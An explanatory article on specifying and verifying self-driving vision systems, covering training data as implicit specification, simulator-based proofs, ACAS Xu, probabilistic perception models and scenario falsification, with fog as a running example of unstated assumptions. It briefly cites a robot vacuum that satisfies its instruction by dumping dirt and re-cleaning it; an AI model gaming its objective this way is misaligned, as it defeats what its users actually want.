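# Specifying Self-Driving Vision Systems: Simulated Conditions, Unforeseen Scenarios and the Case of Fog

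## What it means to specify a car's vision system

A self-driving car observes the road through cameras, often together with radar and laser scanners, and software turns the signals into a description of the car's surroundings. The central part of this software is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train rather than write by hand. They run it on a large collection of road images in which people have marked the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the network's output closely matches the marks. Nobody writes down what the network should do for every image a camera could deliver.

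That makes it hard to judge whether the car is safe. A *specification* states what a system must do, precisely enough for a test or proof to decide whether the system did it. Engineers have to specify a vision system indirectly, through example images, simulators, scenario tests or comparisons with human sight. Each method comes with *assumed conditions*, the environments for which engineers state, test or prove the specification. If those conditions leave out something the car later meets, such as fog, the car can pass every test and still drive into the vehicle ahead.

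### From the image to the brakes

An image from the forward-facing camera of a car on a motorway might be 1,000 by 600 pixels. With a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, it is a list of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255. The *perception component*, the software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, converts this list into a much shorter one: a set of rectangles on the image, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Further software estimates each object's distance and speed. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, uses this description, not the pixels. If the description contains a stationary car 90 m ahead in the same lane, the planner plans a stop and a controller applies the brakes. If the description is empty, the planner holds the car's speed. Some developers now train a single network to go directly from images to steering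 and braking, which removes the intermediate description but does not settle what the network should do.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define the perception task mathematically. T is the function that gives the correct description T(x) of every image x, and C is the function the component actually computes. A misperception is an image for which C(x) differs from T(x). Most misperceptions do no harm. Missing a vehicle may cause a crash if it is close but make no difference if it is far away, and a camera delivers many images a second, so an error in one can disappear in the next. The danger usually comes from a sequence of misperceptions. For example, a car waiting to turn left across traffic may pull out because its software missed the oncoming vehicle in several consecutive images. Salay and colleagues therefore describe hazards as patterns over a whole drive,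 such as the component missing a vehicle within 20 m in at least 30 per cent of the images.

All of this depends on T, and nobody has T written down.

### Why a pedestrian has no definition in pixels

To see the difficulty, try to write the rule for pedestrians. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, start from the obvious wording: in any image that contains pedestrians, whatever the weather or the camera angle, the software detects all of them. To test or prove this, someone must first describe the set of all images that contain pedestrians. Every grid of numbers between 0 and 255 is technically an image, and only a tiny part of those grids shows anything recognisable. A child in a raincoat at dusk and a man half behind a van at noon have no fixed pattern of pixel values in common. There is also a circle in the request. A rule that found every pedestrian in an image without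 error would itself be a perfect perception component, and engineers would simply install it. (Girard-Satabin and colleagues escape by way of a simulator, in which the engineers place the pedestrians themselves and so know where they are.)

In practice, the training images serve as the missing specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, a 2020 white paper by Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, contrasts perception with control. Engineers can usually state mathematically what a controller should do. For perception, they want the component to detect all the objects that matter to the car's decisions and no others, and its training data "forms an implicit specification" of that goal. Each marked image amounts to one entry in the table of T, and training extends the table to unmarked images.

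A specification made of examples can contain a restriction that nobody stated. The author of a written rule can add the words "in clear air", and a reader can then object to them. A collection of images gathered in fine weather carries the same restriction, though nobody decided on it and no sentence records it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) builds on this point by defining a corner case as a case from a region where the training data is thin. Fog, for example, changes the whole image at once. The same foggy motorway can be an ordinary case for one network and a corner case for another, depending on where their developers collected images.

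Engineers can make part of the implicit specification explicit by placing requirements on the data. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) considers a car passing a row of parked vehicles that may hide a pedestrian. It attributes the hazard to the fact that nobody had specified that such hidden areas exist and may contain people. One remedy, in line with ISO/PAS 8800, a standards document on AI in road vehicles, is to require labeled hidden areas in the training set. For testing, Hüger's *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) sorts images of pedestrians into groups such as night, glare, motion blur and distant figures, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result in one group. Both remedies help with conditions that someone has already thought of.

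### An aircraft system whose inputs already have meaning

A comparison with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much of the difficulty of specifying a vision system comes from its pixel inputs. ACAS Xu's designers first stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers then compressed into 45 small neural networks that take up less than three megabytes. The system chooses among five pieces of advice (a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict") using seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its angle, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advice. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that such inputs bypass perception altogether.

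People can write rules about quantities like these. *Reluplex* (2017), named after a program that proves facts about neural networks, lists ten. One requires the network to choose "strong right" whenever an intruding aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with neither aircraft faster than 400 feet per second. The program proved that the network does this for every combination of values in those ranges, not just a sample.

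Two of the other rules failed, and the team drew opposite conclusions. In one case, the program found an input for which a network departed from the original table, so the team retrained the network. Under the other rule, "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst of the five scores when an intruder is far away and much slower. This rule failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the team kept the networks and set the rule aside.

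Rules that hold do not guarantee a safe flight, because each covers only a single decision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line, and they usually found near-collisions within a minute of computing. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. When they narrowed the conditions to an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they could prove that a version of the system that rounds its inputs was safe. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks.

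### The form of a claim

Bak and Tran's result, like every such claim, has the three parts described in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017): a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and a property, Φ. The claim is that S satisfies Φ in E. *Verification* means deciding whether the claim is true and, if it is false, usually finding a counterexample, a particular case in which the system fails. In Bak and Tran's result, S is the rounded networks together with the motion of the aircraft they steer, E is the list of assumptions about sensors, speeds and the intruder, and Φ is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally once they have lost their vertical separation. The claim is false without the assumptions in E, as the case at 964 feet per second shows.

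Engineers sometimes write a specification as a contract. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes a contract as a set of assumptions about the environment and a set of duties the system has when those assumptions hold.

The three-part form also partly gets around the lack of a definition of a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues advise engineers to specify the whole car rather than the network, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This property, Φ, is easy to write in metres and does not mention pixels. The difficulty then moves to the environment, E, which has to include the road. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists traffic, pedestrians and buildings "and so on", and Seshia and colleagues concede that for a city at rush hour it may be impossible even to name all the variables, let alone their values.

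Verification takes E and Φ as given. *Specification correctness* means that the specification, together with the conditions it assumes, captures what people want from the system where they will use it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, make nearly the same distinction between verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The owner wants a clean floor, but the robot can satisfy the instruction perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

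Russell and colleagues argue that no proof can show a specification is correct, because nobody has a formal statement of "desirable" to prove it against. Wing finds a similar circularity in the data. A claim about a trained network requires a description of the images it will process in future, and the people who write that description are likely to repeat the assumptions they made when they trained the network. She suggests checking the description by separate statistical methods, or starting with one small enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there.

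### Three faults on one motorway

Suppose engineers require a car on motorways to detect any stopped vehicle within 100 m ahead and stop short of it. The figure is reasonable, because at 120 km/h the car needs about 86 m to stop, assuming half a second before the brakes take hold and then hard braking on a dry road (slowing by 8 metres per second every second). The engineers had clear air in mind when they chose 100 m, but they may never have written that down.

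The car can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

- **System fault.** On a clear afternoon a white truck stands across the lane against a bright sky, the perception component returns no rectangle for it, and the car does not brake. The rule is sound and the conditions are the ones that the engineers assumed. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a fatal crash of this kind, in which the manufacturer admitted that the camera had not distinguished a white truck from a bright sky. The repair is to the system, usually with more images and more training.
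- **Rule fault.** A component that reports a stopped vehicle in every image never misses one. The car then stands still on an empty motorway and satisfies the rule, since nothing in it forbids false alarms. A less absurd version is a lorry that has broken down on the hard shoulder. It is a stopped vehicle within 100 m, so the car halts in a live lane with traffic coming up behind. Retraining makes this worse, if anything, because a better network follows the bad rule more reliably. Someone has to rewrite Φ.
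- **Conditions fault.** Fog, which weakens the contrast of objects with distance, hides a stopped vehicle until the car is 60 m away. The perception component reports it at once and the brakes work as their designers intended. The car still hits it at about 74 km/h. The claim "in clear air, this car satisfies the rule" remains true, along with every test that supported it, and it gives no information about this morning.

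In one variant of the conditions fault, the car breaks no rule. Suppose a second rule requires the car to hold its speed unless it has detected a vehicle within 100 m. This is harmless in clear air, but in fog the car would obey the rule by continuing at 120 km/h into a road that the camera cannot show. Russell and colleagues also allow for this case, where satisfying a requirement causes harm after its assumption has failed.

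The kind of fault behind a crash depends on what somebody wrote for E. If the developer claimed that the car obeys the rule on motorways in any weather, a crash in fog is a system fault, and the developer owes its customers a better system. If the developer claimed this only for clear air, the car should not have been driving at that speed in fog. If E exists only as a collection of images, engineers have no text they can use to settle which fault it was. A test set drawn from the same collection will not settle it either, because it contains the same weather.

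### Who covers the gap

How much a gap in E matters depends on whether a person is supervising the car. The usual scale comes from SAE, an engineering standards body, and runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, automation everywhere. Up to level 2 the car only assists. As Marko and colleagues explain, the driver remains responsible even when the car is outside the conditions its designers intended or in a situation they never tested. At the higher levels that responsibility passes to the vehicle. (At level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks.)

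On the foggy motorway, an attentive driver slows down when the fog appears, well before the software gives any warning. At 60 km/h, on the same assumptions about the brakes, the car stops in about 26 m, so a warning at 60 m is early enough. A specification written for clear air may therefore be good enough for driver assistance, as long as the driver is watching and acts in time. That can't be taken for granted, since the crash with the white truck involved a partly automated car with a driver in it.

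A driverless car slows down for fog only if an engineer has provided for it. Either the specification has to cover driving in fog, with a speed suited to the distance at which the camera can still show a stopped vehicle, or the car has to detect that conditions no longer match its assumptions and do something safe. Marko and colleagues call for the car to switch to a minimal, safe way of operating and return to normal once the cause has gone. Fremont and colleagues describe two forms of this retreat: a manoeuvre that protects the people in and around the car, even if it ends the trip, or a call to a human supervisor, who may be working remotely. The supervisor can help only if the software detects the fog early enough to make the call.

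## Using a simulator to define correct perception

CAMUS, the framework that Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a driving simulator to specify correct perception, because engineers can describe every scene a simulator can draw, while nobody can describe every image that contains a pedestrian. The simulator starts from *simulator parameters*, settings such as the shape of the road, the positions of the pedestrians and the weather, and computes the image a camera would deliver. CAMUS requires the perception component to recover these settings from the image for every scene the simulator can produce, including scenes that were not in the training data.

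### From settings to image and back

Let s be one complete list of settings, S the set of all lists the simulator accepts, and g the simulator, so that g(s) is an image. (S describes the environment and corresponds to the E of Seshia and colleagues, who use S for the system.) In a realistic simulator, s may contain thousands or even millions of numbers.

Without a simulator, a claim about a network f has two blanks in it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write it like this:

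∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

In words, for every image x in some set, the output f(x) has some property. As the pedestrian rule showed, nobody can fill in either of them from the images alone. The simulator fills both blanks:

∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, p(g(s)))

Here p is the perception component. Engineers can write S as a list of ranges, one for each setting, and Φ can refer to s, which contains the true position of every pedestrian. They no longer need to define a pedestrian in pixels because, for the purposes of the claim, a pedestrian is whatever g draws when s includes one.

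The strictest choice of Φ is that the component recovers everything: p(g(s)) = s for all s in S. Because a network will rarely recover a distance exactly, Girard-Satabin and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance ε:

∀s ∈ S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

If s is the distance to a stopped vehicle and ε is 2 m, the component must report a vehicle at 90 m as between 88 and 92 m away. The planner can allow for this error by braking as if the vehicle were 2 m closer than reported. Engineers can also leave out settings that don't matter to driving, such as image noise or decorative details.

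The framework separates perception, p, from reasoning, r, which decides what the car should do with the recovered settings. Because the claim about p contains no traffic rules, a manufacturer that starts selling its car in another country can keep the proof about p and prove only the new rules for r. Proofs about r are also easier, because its input is a short list of meaningful quantities, much like the input of ACAS Xu. The drawback of the separation is that developers often get better results by training one network to go from image to steering. Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that their approach may look like a step back, but they compare it to the coding rules for critical software, which ban some useful constructions to make programs safer.

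### Proofs about images of 49 pixels

The 2019 version of the paper described an experiment but not its results, which appeared in the 2020 conference version. The "simulator" is a short script that draws one-pixel white obstacles on a small black square, the bottom half of which is a danger zone. Girard-Satabin and colleagues trained a small network on about 500 of these images to choose between "change direction" and "no change". They stated two properties: the network must output "change direction" for every image with an obstacle in the danger zone, and for no other image.

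To check the first property, a translation program writes the network as a logical formula containing every multiplication and addition the network performs. The researchers then add three statements by hand: every pixel is either 0 or 1, at least one pixel in the danger zone is white, and the network still outputs "no change". A solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together, searches for an image that satisfies the formula and all three statements. If it finds one, the researchers can add this counterexample to the training data. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every image the simulator can draw.

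The fastest solver, z3, proved the first property in 0.04 seconds for images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. A second solver proved it for the two smaller sizes but not for the largest within an hour, and two others did not prove it for any of the three sizes.

These results cover only part of the framework. The paper reports nothing for the second property, so a network that always answered "change direction" would pass the published test. Because the task is so simple, the experiment also doesn't separate perception from reasoning, so it never checks the formula p(g(s)) = s with a solver. It is unclear how much work the proof saved. The paper counts 19,650 possible images at the largest size, which is the number of ways to place up to three obstacles on 49 pixels, and a computer could run the network on all of them. However, the paper's description of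 the solver's input allows any pattern of black and white pixels. That allows about 560 trillion images, which is too many to test one at a time, so a proof would be useful for that larger set.

The car's camera image in the earlier motorway example contains 1.8 million numbers, compared with 49 in the largest proof. *Trusted AI new advances in the formal validation of neural networks* (2020), an announcement from CEA List, the institute where two of the researchers worked, named a full-scale system as the next stage. Girard-Satabin's doctoral thesis, *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques* (2021), added an algorithm that divides a proof into parts and works on them in parallel. Two of the CAMUS researchers later helped build a platform that connects different verification tools. In *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes it, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues observe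 that the field's progress is still "heavily geared" towards local robustness, a different and more limited property.

### A complete proof with no fog in it

Suppose the problem of scale is solved. Engineers choose a simulator with three settings: the distance to a stopped vehicle (5 to 150 m), its sideways position on the road and the brightness of the scene. A solver then proves that the component's distance estimate is never off by more than 2 m. This is a much stronger result than any test could give, because it covers every combination of the three settings, including the values between those a tester would try.

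In clear air, the simulator draws the vehicle at level 40 on the scale from 0 to 255, against a background at level 200. The brightness setting multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the vehicle is always a fifth as bright as the background. Fog reduces contrast as distance increases. *Visibility* is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5 per cent. If the visibility is 60 m and the vehicle is 60 m away, only 5 per cent of the original difference of 160 levels remains, so the vehicle is at about level 192 against 200, or 96 per cent as bright as its background. No brightness setting can produce that image, so it lies outside g(S), the set of images the simulator can draw. The proof therefore places no limit on what the component outputs. It could place the vehicle at 60 m or at 140 m, or output an empty road, and the theorem would still be true.

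Adding fog to S, the obvious remedy, makes the claim impossible to satisfy. At 120 m, the remaining difference between the vehicle and the background is 0.4 of a level, and at 150 m it is less than 0.1, so a camera that records whole numbers produces the same image at both distances. The component can give only one answer for that image, and no answer is within 2 m of both 120 m and 150 m. In general, a component can satisfy the claim only if any two lists of settings that produce the same image differ by no more than 2ε. Here ε would have to be at least 15 m, even without considering the empty road, which also produces the same image.

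Engineers would therefore have to rewrite the claim as well as widen S. They could require the component to recover the density of the fog and the position of any vehicle close enough to be visible through it. The reasoning part could then use the density to determine how far ahead is visible and slow the car down if necessary. This specification improves on the original, but engineers can write it only if they have already thought of fog.

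Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulator's images to be both realistic and representative. If the images are not realistic, the network may learn the simulator's simplifications instead of what roads look like. To be representative, they must cover a wide enough variety of situations, which a simulator without fog does not do. A simulator that adds fog as a uniform grey layer, as thick over the bonnet as over the horizon, is not realistic, and a proof would then cover foggy images that no camera produces.

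Neither requirement appears in the formula, and the paper offers no test for either. It does explain that one natural test, requiring g to be able to produce every possible image, would be useless because nearly all of those images are noise. The paper also explains how to state the claim for several simulators at once, using only the settings they have in common. This would protect against quirks in how one simulator draws pedestrians, but it would not help with fog if they all left it out.

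### How far proofs reached by 2026

Most of the field has worked on local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if its answer stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Much of this property's appeal is that it needs no simulator and no definition of a pedestrian, but the changes it covers are tiny. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite results on small colour photographs in which researchers could prove robustness for half the images against changes of up to 0.006 of each pixel's range, or about 1.5 levels out of 255. In the example above, fog changes the vehicle's pixels by 152 levels.

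Direct proof is not yet feasible for networks as large as those used in cars. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) survey the methods and conclude that most realistic, up-to-date networks have too many parameters to verify formally. The number can run into billions. They add that the camera is also hard to model.

Researchers have got further by keeping the scene simple and writing g as geometry. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) calculate a camera's pose (its position and angle) from an image of an object whose exact shape they know, such as a road sign or runway markings. They divide the possible poses into several hundred boxes and, for each box, compute every pixel the object could cover from any pose inside it. When an image arrives, the program discards the boxes that do not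 fit it and uses the object's corners to narrow the rest. If the assumptions hold, the resulting region is certain to contain the true pose. This is close to the CAMUS claim with a tolerance, except that the program calculates the pose without a trained network.

Ladner and colleagues tried the method on 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, taken with a camera that records changes in brightness. The region the method returned contained the true pose every time. On average, it took up 5.5 per cent of the space of possible poses for raw images and 1.2 per cent for images with some of the noise removed. Computing it took two to three and a half seconds per image. The guarantee assumes that the object is clearly visible, that the camera never misses its edges and that no more than 1 per cent of the pixels are wrong. The paper names weather as one reason the object might not be visible.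 Fog also wipes out faint edges, which breaks the assumption that the camera never misses them.

Other recent work concentrates on geometry. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives a network's parameters from the camera's geometry instead of training them, again for a known flat object. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, calculate limits on the images a controller could receive from a range of positions, and test this on standard control problems. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) gives a formula that connects the pose of a moving camera to its pixel values, and uses it to expose weaknesses in a network that recognises runways. All of these methods account for where the camera is, but not for fog between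 the camera and the object.

### Replacing the camera with its error rates

Engineers can measure how often the camera and network together make errors, instead of modelling them. They collect images for which they know the true situation, count the errors, and put the error rates into a model of the car in place of the camera and network. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of a crash. The size of the network does not matter, because the model represents the camera and network only by their error rates.

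*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to automatic braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, brakes only when the perception component detects it, and must stay more than 5 m away. The detection rate depends on distance, so the researchers divide the distance into intervals and count the detections in each. If the component detects the obstacle in 90 out of 100 images, the true rate could plausibly be from about 82 to 95 per cent, because the sample is limited. The model therefore uses a range for each interval instead of a single figure. To have 95 per cent confidence in the whole result with ten intervals, the researchers need 99.5 per cent confidence in each, which widens the ranges. They then widen them again because the detection rate also changes with distance within each interval.

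The method gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of avoiding a collision. The team proves that the true probability lies between these limits with the chosen confidence, assuming the last widening was large enough. In a test using an artificial detector with known true rates, the limits contained the true probability for every interval width the team tried. Without the last widening, the limits contained it only when the intervals were very small.

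The model makes the simplifying assumption that whether the component detects the obstacle depends only on the current distance, and not on whether it detected the obstacle in earlier images. With a 10 per cent chance of a miss in each image, the probability of ten misses in a row is then one in ten billion. But a real component that misses a white truck against a bright sky will probably miss it in the next image as well, since almost nothing in the scene has changed. Salay and colleagues argued that the danger usually comes from such runs of errors.

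The error rates also inherit the weather in which somebody took the images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this can hide. They studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and separated its test images into bright and dark. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the risk that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line over two short stretches:

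| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for light that changes unpredictably. If the risk in any one stretch is at most ε, whatever the condition, then the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. An operator can use this rule without knowing the order of the conditions. However, the list of conditions has to be complete, and the method assumes that an expert can supply it along with images for each condition. If the list omits fog, the rule gives no limit on the risk for a foggy morning.

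Another approach starts from the safety requirement and works back to the errors that the car can tolerate. Mitra and colleagues call these limits a *perception contract*, which states how far the perception component's estimate may depart from the truth in each situation. Engineers prove that the car is safe if the contract holds, and use data to check whether the component meets it. If the proof or the check fails, they shrink the set of conditions and try again. One team used the procedure for automated landing and found ranges of daylight and sun angle in which the system was safe. Engineers can use the procedure to find that a listed condition is too demanding, but someone must first write down the set of conditions.

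### The dispute over guarantees about a model

The same difficulty is central to a wider argument about AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Russell, Tegmark, Seshia and Wing, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification or a limit on the probability of harm, both relative to the world model. Seshia's earlier work made the same kind of claim about cars and aircraft, and the proposal extends it to AI in general.

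Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world. In his view, nobody can model the world accurately enough for a proof to strongly guarantee what will happen in it. CAMUS is a small-scale example of this problem, since its theorem is exact but does not cover the foggy road.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state that a real system satisfies a guarantee if its model does and the assumptions connecting the model to the system hold. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, but they differ over whether anyone can establish the assumptions. Current practice gives the critics some support. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and safety during operation, and found that researchers often leave their assumptions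 about sensing and perception vague and rarely state those about neural networks.

Supporters reply that the world model need not be complete. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, stressed in reply to critics in 2025 that the guarantees are relative to a model, which only has to be good enough for a particular use. The proposal also allows a model to include uncertainty by giving a range of possible outcomes when the exact one is unknown. Supporters also suggest continually comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a safe mode when the two diverge.

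*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) puts part of this into practice. Its method proves safety for a model with ranges of error rates, then uses data from a new environment to calculate how likely it is that the model still applies there. Wider ranges make the model more likely to apply but weaken the safety result. So far the team has tried the method only on two simple simulated tasks. The method also can't assess a new environment without data from it.

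These replies are only partly convincing in the case of the foggy motorway. A model that allows the detection rate at 100 m to fall to almost nothing would cover fog, even if its author never mentioned fog. The proof would then fail at 120 km/h, because the car needs 86 m to stop and might not detect the vehicle until it is 60 m away. The engineers would learn from this that they must limit the speed or find another sensor. But an author who had only measured the component in clear air would have no reason to allow for such a low detection rate.

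## Judging driving behaviour in simulated scenarios

Engineers can also connect the car's complete software to a simulator, let the car drive through simulated traffic and judge what happens on the road instead of what the perception component reports. The network can be of any size because nobody has to translate it into a formula. But the result covers only the drives they have run, whereas a CAMUS proof covers every list of settings.

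Each test needs a *scenario*, a description of what happens on the road, including the other road users and the surroundings. It also needs an *oracle*, the rule for judging whether an observed output or drive is correct.

### A rule for a whole drive

Engineers often write the oracle in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The rule "the gap to the vehicle ahead always exceeds 2 m" becomes

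G (gap > 2 m)

where G, for "globally", means that the condition holds at every moment of the run. Another operator, F, means that something happens eventually, as in F (destination reached).

A plain pass or fail hides how close the car came to breaking the rule, so engineers also compute a margin. For this rule it is the smallest value of the gap minus 2 m during the run:

margin = min over t of (gap(t) − 2 m)

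Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop. In clear air, the self-driving car stops behind it with a smallest gap of 3.5 m, so the margin is 1.5 m and the run passes. In fog, the perception component detects the vehicle later and the smallest gap is 0.8 m, so the margin is −1.2 m and the run fails, even though the cars never touch. For an F rule, the margin is the largest value during the run instead of the smallest, because the condition has to hold only once.

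The usefulness of the margin depends on the formula used to compute it. A crash at 74 km/h and a crash at 20 km/h both have a margin of −2 m, because both bring the gap to zero. In *ScenicRules*, a collection of 19 formal driving rules with scenarios to test them, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) score a collision by the kinetic energy the vehicles lose in it, which separates the two. They score the gap rule by its worst violation, but also tried adding up the violations over the run. This choice can change which of two drives is rated worse. A car that follows at 1.5 m for ten time steps scores 0.5 by the worst violation and 5 by the sum, while a single dip to 0.8 m scores 1.2 either way.

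The 2 m rule also doesn't account for speed. A car that follows 3.5 m behind another at 120 km/h satisfies the rule by the same margin as the car that stopped safely. One of the 19 rules limits the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The car also satisfies that rule, because the gap isn't closing while both vehicles travel at the same speed. Engineers would have to require a larger gap at higher speeds.

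### Drawing scenes from a program

Scenic is a programming language for describing road scenarios. A Scenic program defines a distribution of scenes by giving ranges or probabilities for positions, speeds and behaviour, together with constraints such as "at a four-way junction". In an example from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 m and then hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. The program fixes everything else, and each scene uses one value drawn from each range.

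*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail for scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is described in words, a logical one gives ranges for its parameters, and a concrete one gives each parameter a single value. Scenic lets engineers write the ranges and generate concrete scenarios from them automatically. *VAST* (2026), which tests the driving software Autoware, uses Scenic for this reason. The 1.x versions of OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard format, mainly describe individual concrete scenarios, and version 2.0 was the first to support constraints.

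### The falsification loop

*Falsification* is an automated search for a simulated case in which the system breaks its specification. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit that does this with Scenic programs. It repeats four steps:

1. A sampler draws a value for each setting in the program.
2. The simulator runs the drive with the car's own software in control.
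3. A monitor computes the margin from the recorded drive.
4. The sampler uses the margin to choose the next draw, and the toolkit saves any failing case in a table.

Some samplers do not use the feedback from the last step. They draw settings at random or spread them evenly over the ranges, which gives a varied set of cases. Others concentrate on settings that have produced low margins. Suppose a draw with a visibility of 150 m gives a margin of 1.5 m and one with 90 m gives 0.4 m. Both runs pass, so pass-or-fail results would not show which settings to try next, but the lower margin at 90 m is a reason to try thicker fog.

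Dreossi and colleagues used the toolkit to test a car that has to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when they are less than 15 m away. The sampler could move and turn the objects, change the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and alter the car's speed and reaction time. The tests showed that the network misses the cones when the vehicle behind them is orange, so the car changes lanes too late and hits the vehicle. The tests could reveal this without anyone suspecting orange in particular, but only because colour was one of the settings chosen for variation.

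### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked whether failures found in this way also occur with a real car. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test track in California, and ran Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, through the scenario with the hesitating pedestrian. Their rule was G (distance > 2.5 m), with the distance measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian.

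The car broke the rule in 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated drives. The team picked seven cases (two that failed, three that passed but were close to failures, and two that were clearly safe) and ran them on the track with a real car and a dummy, for a total of 23 runs. The car broke the rule in five of the eight runs of the failing cases and in one of the 15 runs of the others. In one run the car hit the dummy after its software had failed to detect it for at least a second. The team attributed four of the six track failures to planning, with Apollo switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first.

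Individual runs matched the simulation less well. In one case, the smallest distance was 5.85 m in the simulator but 1.94 m in the first run on the track. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs with the same settings. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was good enough to suggest useful tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The margins also made one track run without any contact look worse than a collision, at −0.92 m against −0.44 m. This happened because they were measured from the car's centre, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but only 0.95 m from the side. A pedestrian touching the bumper can therefore be farther from the centre (2.06 m) than one standing safely beside the car (1.58 m).

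All three settings that the search varied concerned the pedestrian's timing. The simulator also had settings for weather and time of day, but the program did not vary them, so the search could not have reached fog even if the team had run more drives.

### When one rule is not enough

A car can obey a single safety rule by hardly driving. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) tested four driving systems in CARLA, a widely used simulator. In each test, two other cars changed lanes around the tested car on a motorway. The rules were G (no crash) and F (destination reached). Each system drove 1,728 times, once for each combination of 144 traffic patterns, four kinds of weather and three starting positions. The crashes counted here are those in which the tested car hit a vehicle in front.

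| Driving system | Crashed | Did not reach the destination | Traffic followed the planned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 228 | 230 | 610 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 |

TCP crashed least because it stopped whenever another vehicle came close in the next lane. It would rank best of the four on the crash rule alone, which would be misleading. The destination rule alone would be just as misleading, because Interfuser crashed and still reached its destination in 194 drives. The last column is a check on the tests. If the other car was supposed to cut in and never did, a pass is little evidence of how the system handles a car cutting in.

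With more rules, a car sometimes has to break one to keep another, for example by leaving its lane to avoid a fallen cyclist. Chang and colleagues therefore rank their rules. The penalty for breaking a rule is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the penalty is 8 for a collision, 4 for breaking the next rule and 1 for breaking each of the two lowest, so a collision has a larger penalty than breaking all the others together.

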